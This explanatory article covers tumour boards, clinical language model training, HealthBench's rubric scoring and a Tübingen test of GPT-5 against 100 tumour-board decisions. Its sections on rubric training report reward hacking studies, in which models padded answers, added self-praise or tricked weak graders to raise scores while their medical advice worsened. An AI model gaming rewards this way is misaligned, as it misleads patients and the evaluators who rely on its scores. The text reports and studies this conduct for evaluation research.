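# Testing a clinical language model against tumour-board decisions instead of its training benchmark

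## Tumour boards and clinical language models

A tumour board is a meeting at which cancer specialists from several disciplines review a patient's case and agree on a treatment recommendation. British hospitals usually call it a multidisciplinary team meeting. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a recommendation from the same case notes, and their makers have begun to promote them for this kind of question. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI featured a patient who had used ChatGPT to settle a disagreement between her doctors about radiotherapy. In response, Capobianco, Della Penna and colleagues (2025) compared the model's advice with past decisions of the tumour board at their own hospital in Tübingen, Germany, in *Clinical Accuracy and Safety Concerns Following GPT-5 Public Demonstration in Cancer Care*. Interpreting such a comparison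 requires knowing how the board and the model each reach a recommendation.

### One patient before the board

A hypothetical 63-year-old woman has rectal bleeding. Her gastroenterologist finds a tumour in the middle third of the rectum, and a pathologist confirms cancer in the biopsy. *Multimodal Preoperative Management of Rectal Cancer*, a review of guidelines, calls for a multidisciplinary discussion of every rectal cancer. *Modern Approaches to Rectal Cancer* exempts tumours that an endoscopist can remove safely and completely, but her tumour has grown too deep for that.

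The second of these reviews lists five specialists who should always attend: an oncologist, a surgeon, a gastroenterologist, a radiologist and a pathologist. An anaesthetist, an internist or a psychologist joins when the case requires one. The colorectal board in Reggio Emilia, Italy, also includes an administrator and a data manager, according to *Impact of Multidisciplinary Team Management on Survival and Recurrence*. Most boards meet weekly for an hour to an hour and a half, according to *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026), a study from Aachen.

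Before the meeting, the referring doctor fills in a registration form. The Aachen forms give the patient's age, the tumour's features and stage, relevant findings and laboratory values, and the performance status, a general fitness score that starts at 0 (fully active). The American College of Surgeons' accreditation standards for rectal cancer include a pathology review, a CT scan to look for distant spread, an MRI scan to stage the tumour locally, and the blood level of carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some bowel tumours release.

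Our patient's CT scan shows no spread, and her performance status is 1, meaning she has trouble only with strenuous activity. On MRI the tumour has grown 4 mm beyond the muscle of the bowel wall and into veins outside the wall, and one lymph node looks affected. The mesorectal fascia, the layer that marks the edge of what the surgeon will remove, is clear by 3 mm. She would like to avoid pelvic radiotherapy if she safely can.

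These findings do not point to one treatment. In the Greater Manchester guideline, Arthur (2026), in *Neoadjuvant and Non-operative Management of Rectal Cancer*, puts a tumour like hers in an "intermediate" group and gives several routes:

- five sessions of radiotherapy, then surgery straight away;
- total neoadjuvant therapy, meaning both radiotherapy and chemotherapy before any operation, for a fit patient with two or more adverse features (she has two, the node and the veins);
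- six cycles of chemotherapy without planned radiotherapy, which a board may debate for selected patients who want to avoid pelvic radiation.

The third route rests largely on a trial called PROSPECT, in which patients who started with chemotherapy had radiotherapy only if the tumour shrank too little. After five years, 80% of them were alive and free of disease, against 78.6% of those who had chemoradiotherapy. Arthur is cautious about the result because the trial enrolled many patients whom Manchester surgeons would have operated on without prior treatment. A fourth route is to operate first. The European guideline, as Arthur summarises it, suggests this when a tumour has grown 5 mm or less beyond the muscle, even with an affected node, provided that the fascia and the pelvic-floor muscles are clear and the cancer has not broken out of the node. On those criteria alone, she could have surgery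 first.

The board chooses among these through discussion. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) draws on 611 cases from recordings of board meetings on YouTube. The median discussion lasted 17 minutes, with 28 contributions from specialists. Hospitals that publish their meetings may pick instructive cases, so a routine case on a full weekly list probably gets less time. In one recording, a participant proposed a second course of radiotherapy for a man with prostate cancer. The radiation oncologist pointed out that the area had already received 71.8 gray, a full treatment dose. The board dropped the proposal and, after 32 contributions, settled on monitoring. If the written summary had omitted the earlier dose, nobody working from the summary alone could have caught the mistake, and a language model usually has only the summary.

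The laboratory has not yet reported whether our patient's tumour has lost mismatch repair, a system that corrects errors in DNA. Arthur's intermediate group covers only tumours in which the system works. Tumours without it often respond to immunotherapy and are treated on a separate pathway. So the board records a conditional recommendation. If repair is intact, she should have total neoadjuvant therapy, with short radiotherapy and surgery as an acceptable alternative. If repair is deficient, her case comes back to the next meeting.

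Outright requests for more tests are fairly uncommon in the published series. The Aachen board made one in 3 of 50 patients with bile duct cancer. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board at CHA Bundang Medical Center in South Korea chose "further evaluation" in 2 of 107 cases. The Bundang records also grade how firmly the specialists agreed, with high confidence in 88 cases, moderate in 12 and low in 7. Most hospitals' records show only the recommendation, with no such grading. The surgeon then takes the recommendation to the patient, who may prefer the alternative or refuse both.

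### Molecular tumour boards

A molecular tumour board chooses treatment based on the genetic changes in a patient's tumour. It typically sees patients for whom the ordinary board has no good options left. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* describes one in Augsburg, Germany, that takes patients with advanced or rare cancers that lack standard options. Our patient might come before such a board years later, if her cancer returned and the usual drugs stopped working.

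The membership changes accordingly. *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features* (Russo, Giacobini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of molecular tumour boards. Oncologists sat on the board in 63 of them, pathologists in 52, geneticists in 42, bioinformaticians in 36 and surgeons in only 12. Preparing for the meeting also takes more work, because someone has to look up each mutation in databases and journals. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of 38.4 days for analysis and discussion combined.

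Tumour boards usually name a drug, often with a grade for the strength of the evidence. A Canadian board for biliary cancers prefers drugs approved for the patient's disease, then clinical trials, then drugs approved for other diseases, according to *Molecular Tumor Board-Guided Targeted Treatments for Biliary Tract Cancers*. The Zurich board in *Precision Oncology Guided by Genomic Profiling in Breast Cancer* issues a structured report and leaves the final decision to the treating physician and the patient.

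It is uncertain whether treatment guided by a molecular tumour board helps patients live longer. In the randomised trials that Russo and colleagues pooled, such treatment lowered the risk of progression by 27%. The estimated reduction in the risk of death was 13%, with a confidence interval that just includes no effect. The same uncertainty would apply to the recommendations of a model that matched these boards perfectly.

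### How developers make a clinical language model

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers usually set in three steps.

The first step is pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, check what probability it gave to the token that follows. They then adjust the parameters to raise that probability, which means minimising the sum of −log p(next token | text so far). To get good at predicting the next word of an oncology paper, a model has to learn a good deal of oncology, including whatever was out of date in the text. Some developers add a further round of training on medical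 literature.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a clinical question with another clinical question. In the second step, fine-tuning, developers correct this by collecting questions paired with good answers, such as a case summary with a specialist's recommendation, and training the model to predict the answers. The model learns the form of a reply and some of the content, but only by imitating the examples.

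In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A grader gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or a language model with marking instructions. The procedure favours any change that raises the average reward, and no step checks whether a patient would be better off.

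Li and colleagues trained a small general-purpose model on tumour-board discussions, first with fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. They scored how well the conclusions of its simulated boards matched those of the real boards, on a scale from 1 to 5. On held-out recordings, the score rose from 1.58 to 1.67 after fine-tuning and to 1.86 after reinforcement learning. The model improved, but from a low starting score, and the best of the 14 models they tested reached 2.78.

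A language model can be called "clinical" because of how it is used or how it was made. The models in the Tübingen, Aachen and Bundang tests were general commercial products, and the hospitals gave them no special medical training.

### Benchmarks, rubrics and rewards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models can be compared on the same tasks. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but a treatment recommendation is free text. To score free text, benchmark developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth some number of points. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has published the test data and grading methods of HealthBench, its health benchmark, for anyone to use.

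Here is a toy rubric for the woman with rectal cancer, worth 10 points, applied to three possible answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a treatment that the board listed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Asks for the mismatch repair result first | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions her fitness and her wishes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Answer A recommends only total neoadjuvant therapy. Answer B recommends immediate surgery, against the board's decision, but mentions the missing result and the patient's fitness and wishes. Answers A and B tie. Answer C adds one sentence to answer A: "Check mismatch repair status, and consider the patient's fitness and preferences."

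When the rubric is used as an exam, it gives each case a score, and the average over many cases is the model's benchmark result. Each case's score can also be used as the reward in reinforcement learning, which pushes the model from A towards C. That is an improvement in this case because the repair result is missing. But a model could learn to add the extra sentence to every cancer case, including those where the result is already on the form. Unless a rubric deducts points for needless requests, this habit goes unpenalised, and the average rises even though the model may recommend the same treatments as before.

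### Checking from outside

If a company trains its model to score well on a measure and then announces a higher score, how can an outsider tell whether the model's cancer advice improved?

One way to test a model is an independent evaluation, in which people who neither built the model nor depend on its builders choose the cases, run the model on them and grade the answers. Jo and colleagues cite as a warning a commercial sepsis-prediction model that many hospitals had installed. When outsiders tested it at a single centre, it performed substantially worse than its development data had suggested.

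The evaluators also need something to compare the answers with, and this is the reference standard. In a tumour-board test it is the recommendation that the board recorded for the same patient. Its attraction is that real specialists made the decision for a real patient, for reasons that had nothing to do with testing a model. The usual result is the concordance, the share of cases in which model and board match:

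concordance = matching cases ÷ all cases compared

Evaluators decide what counts as a match. In Tübingen, where the board sometimes listed several options, agreement with any one of them was enough, so our patient's model could have matched the board by naming either of its two treatments. At Bundang, the researchers classified a combined plan by its first treatment. Under that rule, two plans for total neoadjuvant therapy would count as different answers if one started with chemotherapy and the other with radiotherapy.

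Anything arbitrary in the board's choice also affects concordance. A second board with the same scans and the European guideline might have sent this woman straight to surgery, and answer B would then have matched. Palzer and colleagues therefore state that they did not interpret concordance as a measure of clinical correctness.

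## Why the training benchmark cannot certify the model

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. Three months later it released GPT-5 and cited HealthBench results as evidence that the new model handled health questions better than its predecessors. The same company built the model, wrote the benchmark and reported the score. That does not make the score wrong, and OpenAI's account of GPT-5 describes HealthBench only as a test. But a score can rise without the advice improving, as the toy rubric showed, and very little of HealthBench concerns the decisions a tumour board makes.

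### How HealthBench produces a score

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. OpenAI created the benchmark with about 250 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare*. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, or roughly ten per conversation. Unlike the toy rubric, these include negative criteria, each describing a fault that a good reply avoids.

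A second language model does the grading. It reads the conversation and the reply, and decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is

score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

A reply "meets" a negative criterion when it contains the fault, so the points come off the total.

Suppose the woman with rectal cancer asks a chatbot whether she can skip the radiotherapy her surgeon mentioned. Here is an invented rubric for her question, applied to three replies.

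| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the answer depends on her scans | +7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Suggests asking what the tumour board recommended | +5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions the mismatch repair test | +3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Assures her that she can safely skip radiotherapy | −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Total out of 15 | | 12 (80%) | 4 (27%) | 7 (47%) |

Replies 2 and 3 give her the same unsafe assurance, but Reply 3 scores 20 percentage points higher because it also mentions a laboratory test. The formula adds points, so a useful remark can partly offset a dangerous one.

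### Cancer treatment in HealthBench

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label the questions in six health benchmarks by topic, purpose and the kind of data they contain. After they excluded questions that seemed to come from health professionals, 3,692 of the 5,000 HealthBench conversations remained. Of these, 85 (2.3%) were about cancer, including 25 about breast cancer and 16 about colorectal cancer. The researchers labelled topic and purpose separately, so the 85 can include questions about screening or symptoms as well as treatment.

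The documents a tumour board works from are just as rare. Laboratory results appeared in 82 of the 3,692 conversations, imaging findings in 43, and text copied from medical records in 17. More than three-quarters of the conversations contained no objective data.

Cancer may be more common among the 1,308 conversations that the team set aside than among the rest. Even if it were ten times as common, it would be the topic of fewer than 8% of all HealthBench conversations. The labels seem sound, because two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 questions and judged 97% of the labels reasonable.

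Such a small share has little effect on the average. If two models performed identically except on those 85 conversations, where one got full marks and the other got nothing, their HealthBench results would differ by 1.7 points. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that benchmarks offer almost no evidence of how well models handle the topics they neglect; they do not claim that models do worse on those topics. For treatment decisions in cancer, this lack of evidence remains even if the developer kept HealthBench out of the training process entirely.

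### Three kinds of dependence

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. HealthBench is vulnerable because its conversations and grading methods are public, and other researchers now build on them, as in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental-health subset. A developer that gathers text from the web could collect the release by accident. The physicians' criteria would do more damage than the questions because they are effectively an answer key.

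Outsiders need only access to the model to check for contamination. They can enter the first half of a test conversation and see whether the model continues it word for word. If the developer reveals token probabilities, they can also compare the original wording with a fresh paraphrase; an unusually high probability for the original suggests that it was in the training data. A negative result on either test is weaker evidence than a positive one, since a model can benefit from a text that it cannot reproduce. A model whose training data ends before May 2025 cannot have been trained on the release.

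Using the rubric as the reward can inflate the score even if the developer keeps every test conversation out of the training set, because the criteria for test conversations resemble those used in training. Outsiders can rarely observe this directly and depend on what the developer publishes about its rewards. Without that information, they can get some indication by comparing an older and a newer version of the model. If the newer version scores higher on the benchmark but physicians who have not seen the rubric prefer the older one's replies, training on the rubric is a plausible cause. Much longer replies are another sign, though a developer may have lengthened them for unrelated reasons.

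The third kind of dependence, selection, leaves no trace in the training data. Developers produce many versions of a model and may release the one with the best benchmark score. Part of that version's lead is then luck. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across conversations, the average over 5,000 conversations has a standard error of 30 ÷ √5,000, or about 0.42 points. The best of 20 equally good versions will on average score 1.87 standard errors, or 0.8 points, above the mean. This is a small effect, and 0.8 is an upper estimate because all versions answer the same questions and share some of their random error.

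A systematic preference in the grader matters more. If the grader tends to give long answers higher scores, a developer who picks the highest-scoring version will keep picking long-winded ones, and a larger benchmark will not correct the error. To learn how the developer chose a version, an outsider needs records of how many versions it compared and on which tests. Without those records, the best available check is a new test that the developer did not use to make the choice.

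### OpenAI's account of GPT-5

The health evaluations section of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the GPT-5 models' scores on HealthBench, which OpenAI used to measure performance and safety, and compares them with those of its earlier models. The passage on training does not mention HealthBench and names only broad data sources, such as public internet text, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. It adds that OpenAI trained the reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

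OpenAI is more specific about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user. According to the card, its researchers scored replies for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI discloses no such use of HealthBench, but the card neither establishes nor rules out that HealthBench was used in GPT-5's training. OpenAI says it improved GPT-5's performance in health, which it describes as one of ChatGPT's three most common uses, but does not explain how. In the passages on health and training, it also does not say whether anyone removed HealthBench from the web text or consulted HealthBench scores when choosing the version to release.

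The same card describes a stronger arrangement for virology. To test whether GPT-5 could solve laboratory problems in that field, OpenAI used 350 questions that it describes as "fully held-out", from two outside organisations, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. A comparable private set of cancer cases would resolve the concern about contamination, but it would not by itself rule out a general habit of writing for graders.

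In its discussion of deception, OpenAI warns that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

### What happens when researchers train on rubrics

Several research groups have published details of how they trained models on medical rubrics, so the dependence is documented in these cases. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained on HealthBench itself, randomly assigning 4,000 conversations to training and keeping the other 1,000 for the test. They trained models from the open Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and used a larger Qwen3 model as the grader. With the usual weighted sum as the reward, final scores rose with model size from 0.556 to 0.762. When the models trained on one type of criterion at a time, such as accuracy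 and then completeness, scores ranged from 0.576 to 0.788.

Memorised answers cannot explain these results, since the models had not trained on the test conversations. But the training and test criteria come from the same project and share its conventions. A model can learn that such criteria often credit a reminder to see a doctor or a list of warning signs, and add these to its answers in new conversations without learning any medicine. To determine whether a model has learned medicine or only these conventions, researchers need a second measure that differs from the reward, because a held-out score of this kind cannot separate the two.

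*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical questions from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-generated rubrics, and then graded it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. On the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training reward, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the consensus criteria, which practising clinicians wrote and which concern whether the reply makes the right decision for the user, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both sets, so a change of grader cannot explain the gap.

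One test message said only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for the case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Two other language models also compared the trained and untrained versions' medical answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained version's answers in about two-thirds of the comparisons, and a GPT-5.6 model chose them in 94%.

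The researchers had found the incentive before any training took place. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them and recorded how the reward changed:

- naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points;
- recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3;
- deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the last two changes are within the noise. Under this reward, a model scores higher by naming more things and loses almost nothing by leaving out the decision. This is the same problem as with reply 3 in the table above, repeated over many training steps.

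The team's attempts to fix the problem make this explanation persuasive. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the consensus criteria barely recovered, to 27.1. When the team kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only for groups of criteria that the answer met together, the score recovered to 34.9. Their full method, which adds conditions that void a whole group, reached 36.8. All three scores are far below the untrained model's 54.1. But the untrained model gave cautious answers that missed most of the conversation-specific criteria, so the comparison does not show that it was better in every respect.

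When the team instead trained a model to copy RubricHub's example answers, with no reward, its score on the consensus criteria rose to 66.3. The same medical questions therefore helped or harmed the model depending on how the researchers used them.

### Weak graders and incomplete rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked how much reward hacking comes from mistakes by the grader. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one. They compared both graders with a reference panel of three leading models from different companies. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%.

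Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all new credits

This rate climbed from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. By the end of the weak-grader run, most of the model's apparent learning showed up only in the grader's marks. The graders made similar mistakes in both runs. They gave credit when an answer met only one half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or stayed on topic without making the required point.

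HealthBench was a useful outside check because the researchers had not trained on it. The weak-grader run reached its highest HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The strong-grader run continued to improve, reaching 0.316.

Even after training with the stronger grader, the panel's preference depended on whether its members used the rubric. When they compared the trained model with its untrained version using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

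Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics leave too much out. About 90% of the weight in their training rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways the answer could mislead. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76% and 22.5%, but it also gives most of its weight to what an answer should contain. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this explanation is correlational, and they trained only one model per setting.

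Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took a more controlled approach and planted the flaw themselves. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HealthBench with this reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had a chosen superficial feature and 0 otherwise. In one run the feature was self-praise, meaning that the answer contained explicit praise of itself. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, while the run with the self-praise bonus ended at 36.1.

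Two milder cases are more troubling because anyone who saw only the final score would have recorded a small improvement. A model trained with a bonus for particular words scored 44.4, and one trained with a bonus for phrases of blessing scored 43.2. Both had learned to exploit the bonus, and both still scored higher than the untrained model. However, a bonus for a certain layout had no visible effect on the HealthBench run, so models do not find every flaw in a reward.

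These experiments used small open models, and other language models did nearly all the judging. OpenAI has far more capable graders and has not described its reward for health conversations. The results show that rubric training can raise a medical benchmark score while the advice gets worse, but not whether anything similar happened to GPT-5.

### Complete answers with more factual errors

A model can also score high on a rubric it was not trained on and still be inaccurate. For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) collected 282 questions that patients and relatives had asked a pancreatic cancer helpline. For each question, two oncology fellows (doctors in specialist training) independently wrote a rubric, software merged the two, and a third fellow made the final decisions. This produced 3,130 criteria in total. The team then tested 22 models, using GPT-5 to grade the answers.

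OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score, 82.3%, followed by Grok-4 with 80.4% and GPT-5 with 78.4%. To check accuracy separately, the researchers split each answer into factual statements and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro verify them with web search. They counted a statement as an error only if both models rejected it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro made at least one error in 6.0% of their answers, the lowest rate, and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B did so in 53.8%, the highest. Despite its top rubric score, o3 made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models in the comparison.

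Answer length may explain part of this. If every statement has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 statements contains an error about 5% of the time, and an answer with 40 statements about 18% of the time. A more thorough model could therefore mislead more patients even with the same error rate per statement. Whatever the cause, a reader relying only on the rubric score would have favoured o3 without any warning about its errors.

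Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write rubrics for the same questions. Scores under these rubrics were 17.9 points higher on average than under the fellows' rubrics, although the models ranked in broadly the same order. Percentage scores from different rubrics therefore cannot be compared directly.

### What a benchmark score still tells an outsider

HealthBench is still useful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one set of HealthBench criteria exposed the damage that another set had missed. The benchmark also revealed the decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader run. It worked in both cases because the researchers had kept the relevant criteria out of training. A developer who publishes separate results for the consensus criteria, and confirms that those criteria were not used in the reward, gives outsiders considerably more information than a single average would.

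Checks by physicians also help show whether the grading can be trusted. In PanCanBench, two fellows and the GPT-5 grader marked the same 424 criteria. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.52 between the two fellows and 0.53 between the grader and the fellows, so the grader agreed with the fellows about as well as they agreed with each other. But a kappa near 0.5 leaves plenty of disagreement, and agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion cannot show that the criteria cover what matters.

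A third party can run the benchmark to confirm that the developer reported its score correctly and to show how much the result depends on the set-up. The untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored about 26 on HealthBench in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and 42.8 in the study by Wang and colleagues, a larger difference than any of their training runs produced on that benchmark. Comparisons between models mean little unless the grader and settings are the same. Third parties can also have commercial interests. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used HealthBench to evaluate a medical assistant in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*. They were independent of OpenAI, which wrote the benchmark, but they had a commercial interest in health AI because the company Synduct funded the work and employed them.

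In April 2026, Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI addressed one of HealthBench's weaknesses by releasing HealthBench Professional, which uses real conversations with clinicians. OpenAI reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, against 43.7 for physicians. The physicians' score makes the model's result easier to interpret, but it does not show that the model would treat patients better than they would. A doctor who writes three correct sentences can leave many criteria unmet, so the physicians' shortfall from 100 reflects the rubric as much as their ability.

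The ranking of models changes from one test to another, which may suggest overfitting, meaning a fit to one test that does not carry over to others. GPT-5's reasoning version scored 46.2% and o3 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, but o3 finished ahead of GPT-5 on PanCanBench. A comparison of general and specialised clinical tools in *Nature Medicine* also found that the leading model depended on the test.

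Overfitting would produce such a reversal, but so would several ordinary causes. PanCanBench covers one disease and uses real questions from patients, while HealthBench covers all of medicine. The two benchmarks also use different graders and settings. A model can be better at one kind of task than another. When two models have similar scores, chance can also reverse their order.

A test more convincing than a change in ranking alone needs both new questions that match the old ones in subject, difficulty and authorship, and a comparison model that could not have seen the old ones. Suppose that model A scores 70 on the published questions and 60 on the new ones, while model B, which its developer trained before the benchmark existed, scores 60 and 58. Model B's drop suggests that the new questions are about 2 points harder. Model A lost the other 8 points probably because it depended on the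 published questions.

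## The test of GPT-5 against 100 tumour-board decisions

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025), describes it as the company's "best model yet for health-related questions" and as more of an active "thought partner" than earlier models, one that raises concerns and asks questions unprompted. It also claims that GPT-5's benchmark gains "show up in everyday use", but warns that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional.

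The patient at the launch event, whose doctors had disagreed about radiotherapy, illustrated the claim. But Fierce Healthcare reported that she had used "ChatGPT-4", an earlier model, when deciding and had tried GPT-5 only afterwards, so her story was not evidence of how well GPT-5 advises on radiotherapy. That same month, Capobianco and colleagues, who work in surgery, internal medicine and digital health at University Hospital Tübingen, ran their own test, which they describe as a "rapid audit".

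### How the test worked

The cases came from the hospital's gastrointestinal tumour board between March 2022 and December 2023. The researchers left out patients who were in clinical trials or had atypical diagnoses. They then drew a simple random sample of 20 patients from each of five tumour groups: oesophageal, gastric, pancreatic, hepatobiliary (liver and bile ducts) and colorectal. The median age was 64.5, and 64 of the 100 patients were men. Each group counts equally in the overall result, whatever its share of the board's usual work.

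Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5, received the same anonymised case narratives. The prompt asked the model to act as a gastrointestinal tumour board and give a guideline-style treatment recommendation in German, in one or two sentences. The researchers used OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, rather than the ChatGPT website. For the two older models, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 0.8 to imitate ChatGPT. GPT-5 does not let users change this setting.

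According to OpenAI's system card, "GPT-5" in the API is the version that reasons at length before it answers. The card lists this version as the successor to o3, an earlier reasoning model, and a faster version as the successor to GPT-4o. The Tübingen test therefore compared a reasoning model with two models that do not reason in this way, which should have favoured GPT-5. However, OpenAI ran its launch evaluations at high reasoning effort, and Capobianco and colleagues do not report which setting they used.

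Two blinded clinicians independently sorted every recommendation from the board and the models into one of nine treatment categories, including surgery, systemic therapy (drugs that act throughout the body) and supportive care. They resolved disagreements by discussion. A model matched the board if its recommendation fell into the same category as the board's, or as any one of the board's options when it had listed several.

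This rule ignores differences within a category but treats any difference between categories as a mismatch. If the board recommended one chemotherapy regimen and the model another, the case would count as a match because both are systemic therapy, even if the patient was too frail for the model's choice. If the model proposed immediate surgery for the woman with rectal cancer, its answer would not match her board's decision, even if the operation was a reasonable alternative.

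### Results by tumour group

GPT-5 and GPT-4o each matched the board in 85 of 100 cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 79.

| Tumour group | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal | 17/20 | 19/20 | 20/20 | 84–100% |
| Pancreatic | 16/20 | 19/20 | 17/20 | 64–95% |
| Gastric | 15/20 | 17/20 | 18/20 | 70–97% |
| Colorectal | 15/20 | 16/20 | 14/20 | 48–85% |
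| Hepatobiliary | 16/20 | 14/20 | 16/20 | 58–92% |
| All | 79/100 | 85/100 | 85/100 | 77–91% |

The published paper doesn't label the pancreatic row, but pancreatic cancer is the only group missing from the other labels. The paper also gives GPT-4o's range across the groups as 80–95%, which is inconsistent with its count of 14 of 20 (70%) for hepatobiliary cancer. The counts add up to 85 only if the 14 is correct.

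The researchers compared all three models together using Cochran's Q test and each pair using McNemar's test. McNemar's test considers only patients for whom just one of the two models matched the board, and measures whether those cases favour one model more than chance would. None of the differences was statistically significant (p ≥ 0.21 throughout), including the six-case gap between GPT-4o-mini and the two larger models, so the tests could not confirm that either larger model was better than the small one.

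GPT-4o and GPT-5 matched the board equally often, but not always on the same patients. GPT-5 had four more matches than GPT-4o across the oesophageal, gastric and hepatobiliary groups, and four fewer across the pancreatic and colorectal groups. Only one of the two models therefore matched the board for at least eight patients. The counts allow up to 30 such patients, and the paper does not give the actual number.

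Capobianco and colleagues write that GPT-5 made gains in some cancers and showed weaknesses in colorectal cancer. Their repeat runs give reason to doubt both statements. When they ran each model again on a balanced subset of 20 cases, the number of matches varied by up to two. GPT-5 had two fewer colorectal matches than GPT-4o, and the two models differed by no more than two matches in any group.

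GPT-5's matches ranged from 14 to 20 across the five tumour groups. If its true rate of disagreement were the same in every group, chance would still produce a spread at least this uneven about one time in ten. The colorectal result is worth following up in a larger sample, but it does not establish that GPT-5 gives worse advice on bowel cancer than on other cancers.

### The same models on HealthBench

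OpenAI reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, the fast version 25.5% and GPT-4o 0.0%. In their test, the Tübingen researchers found no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

HealthBench Hard, on which GPT-4o scored zero, consists of examples on which existing models from several companies had done worst and which still seemed to be of high quality. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, described how his team selected them in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Medical Intelligence*. Selecting examples this way puts the existing models at a disadvantage against later ones, so the subset probably overstates the typical gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

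A reply that contains enough faults can receive a negative score. Under the official protocol, as described in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), evaluators average the scores of all conversations and raise any negative average to zero. GPT-4o's reported 0.0% may therefore have been a negative average.

On the full benchmark, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.32 and o3 scored 0.60, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 substantially outperforms o3, which would put its score at roughly twice that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. The exact ratio is uncertain because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a newer GPT-4o, and the Tübingen paper doesn't give a version date for its GPT-4o.

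### Why GPT-5 improved on one test and not the other

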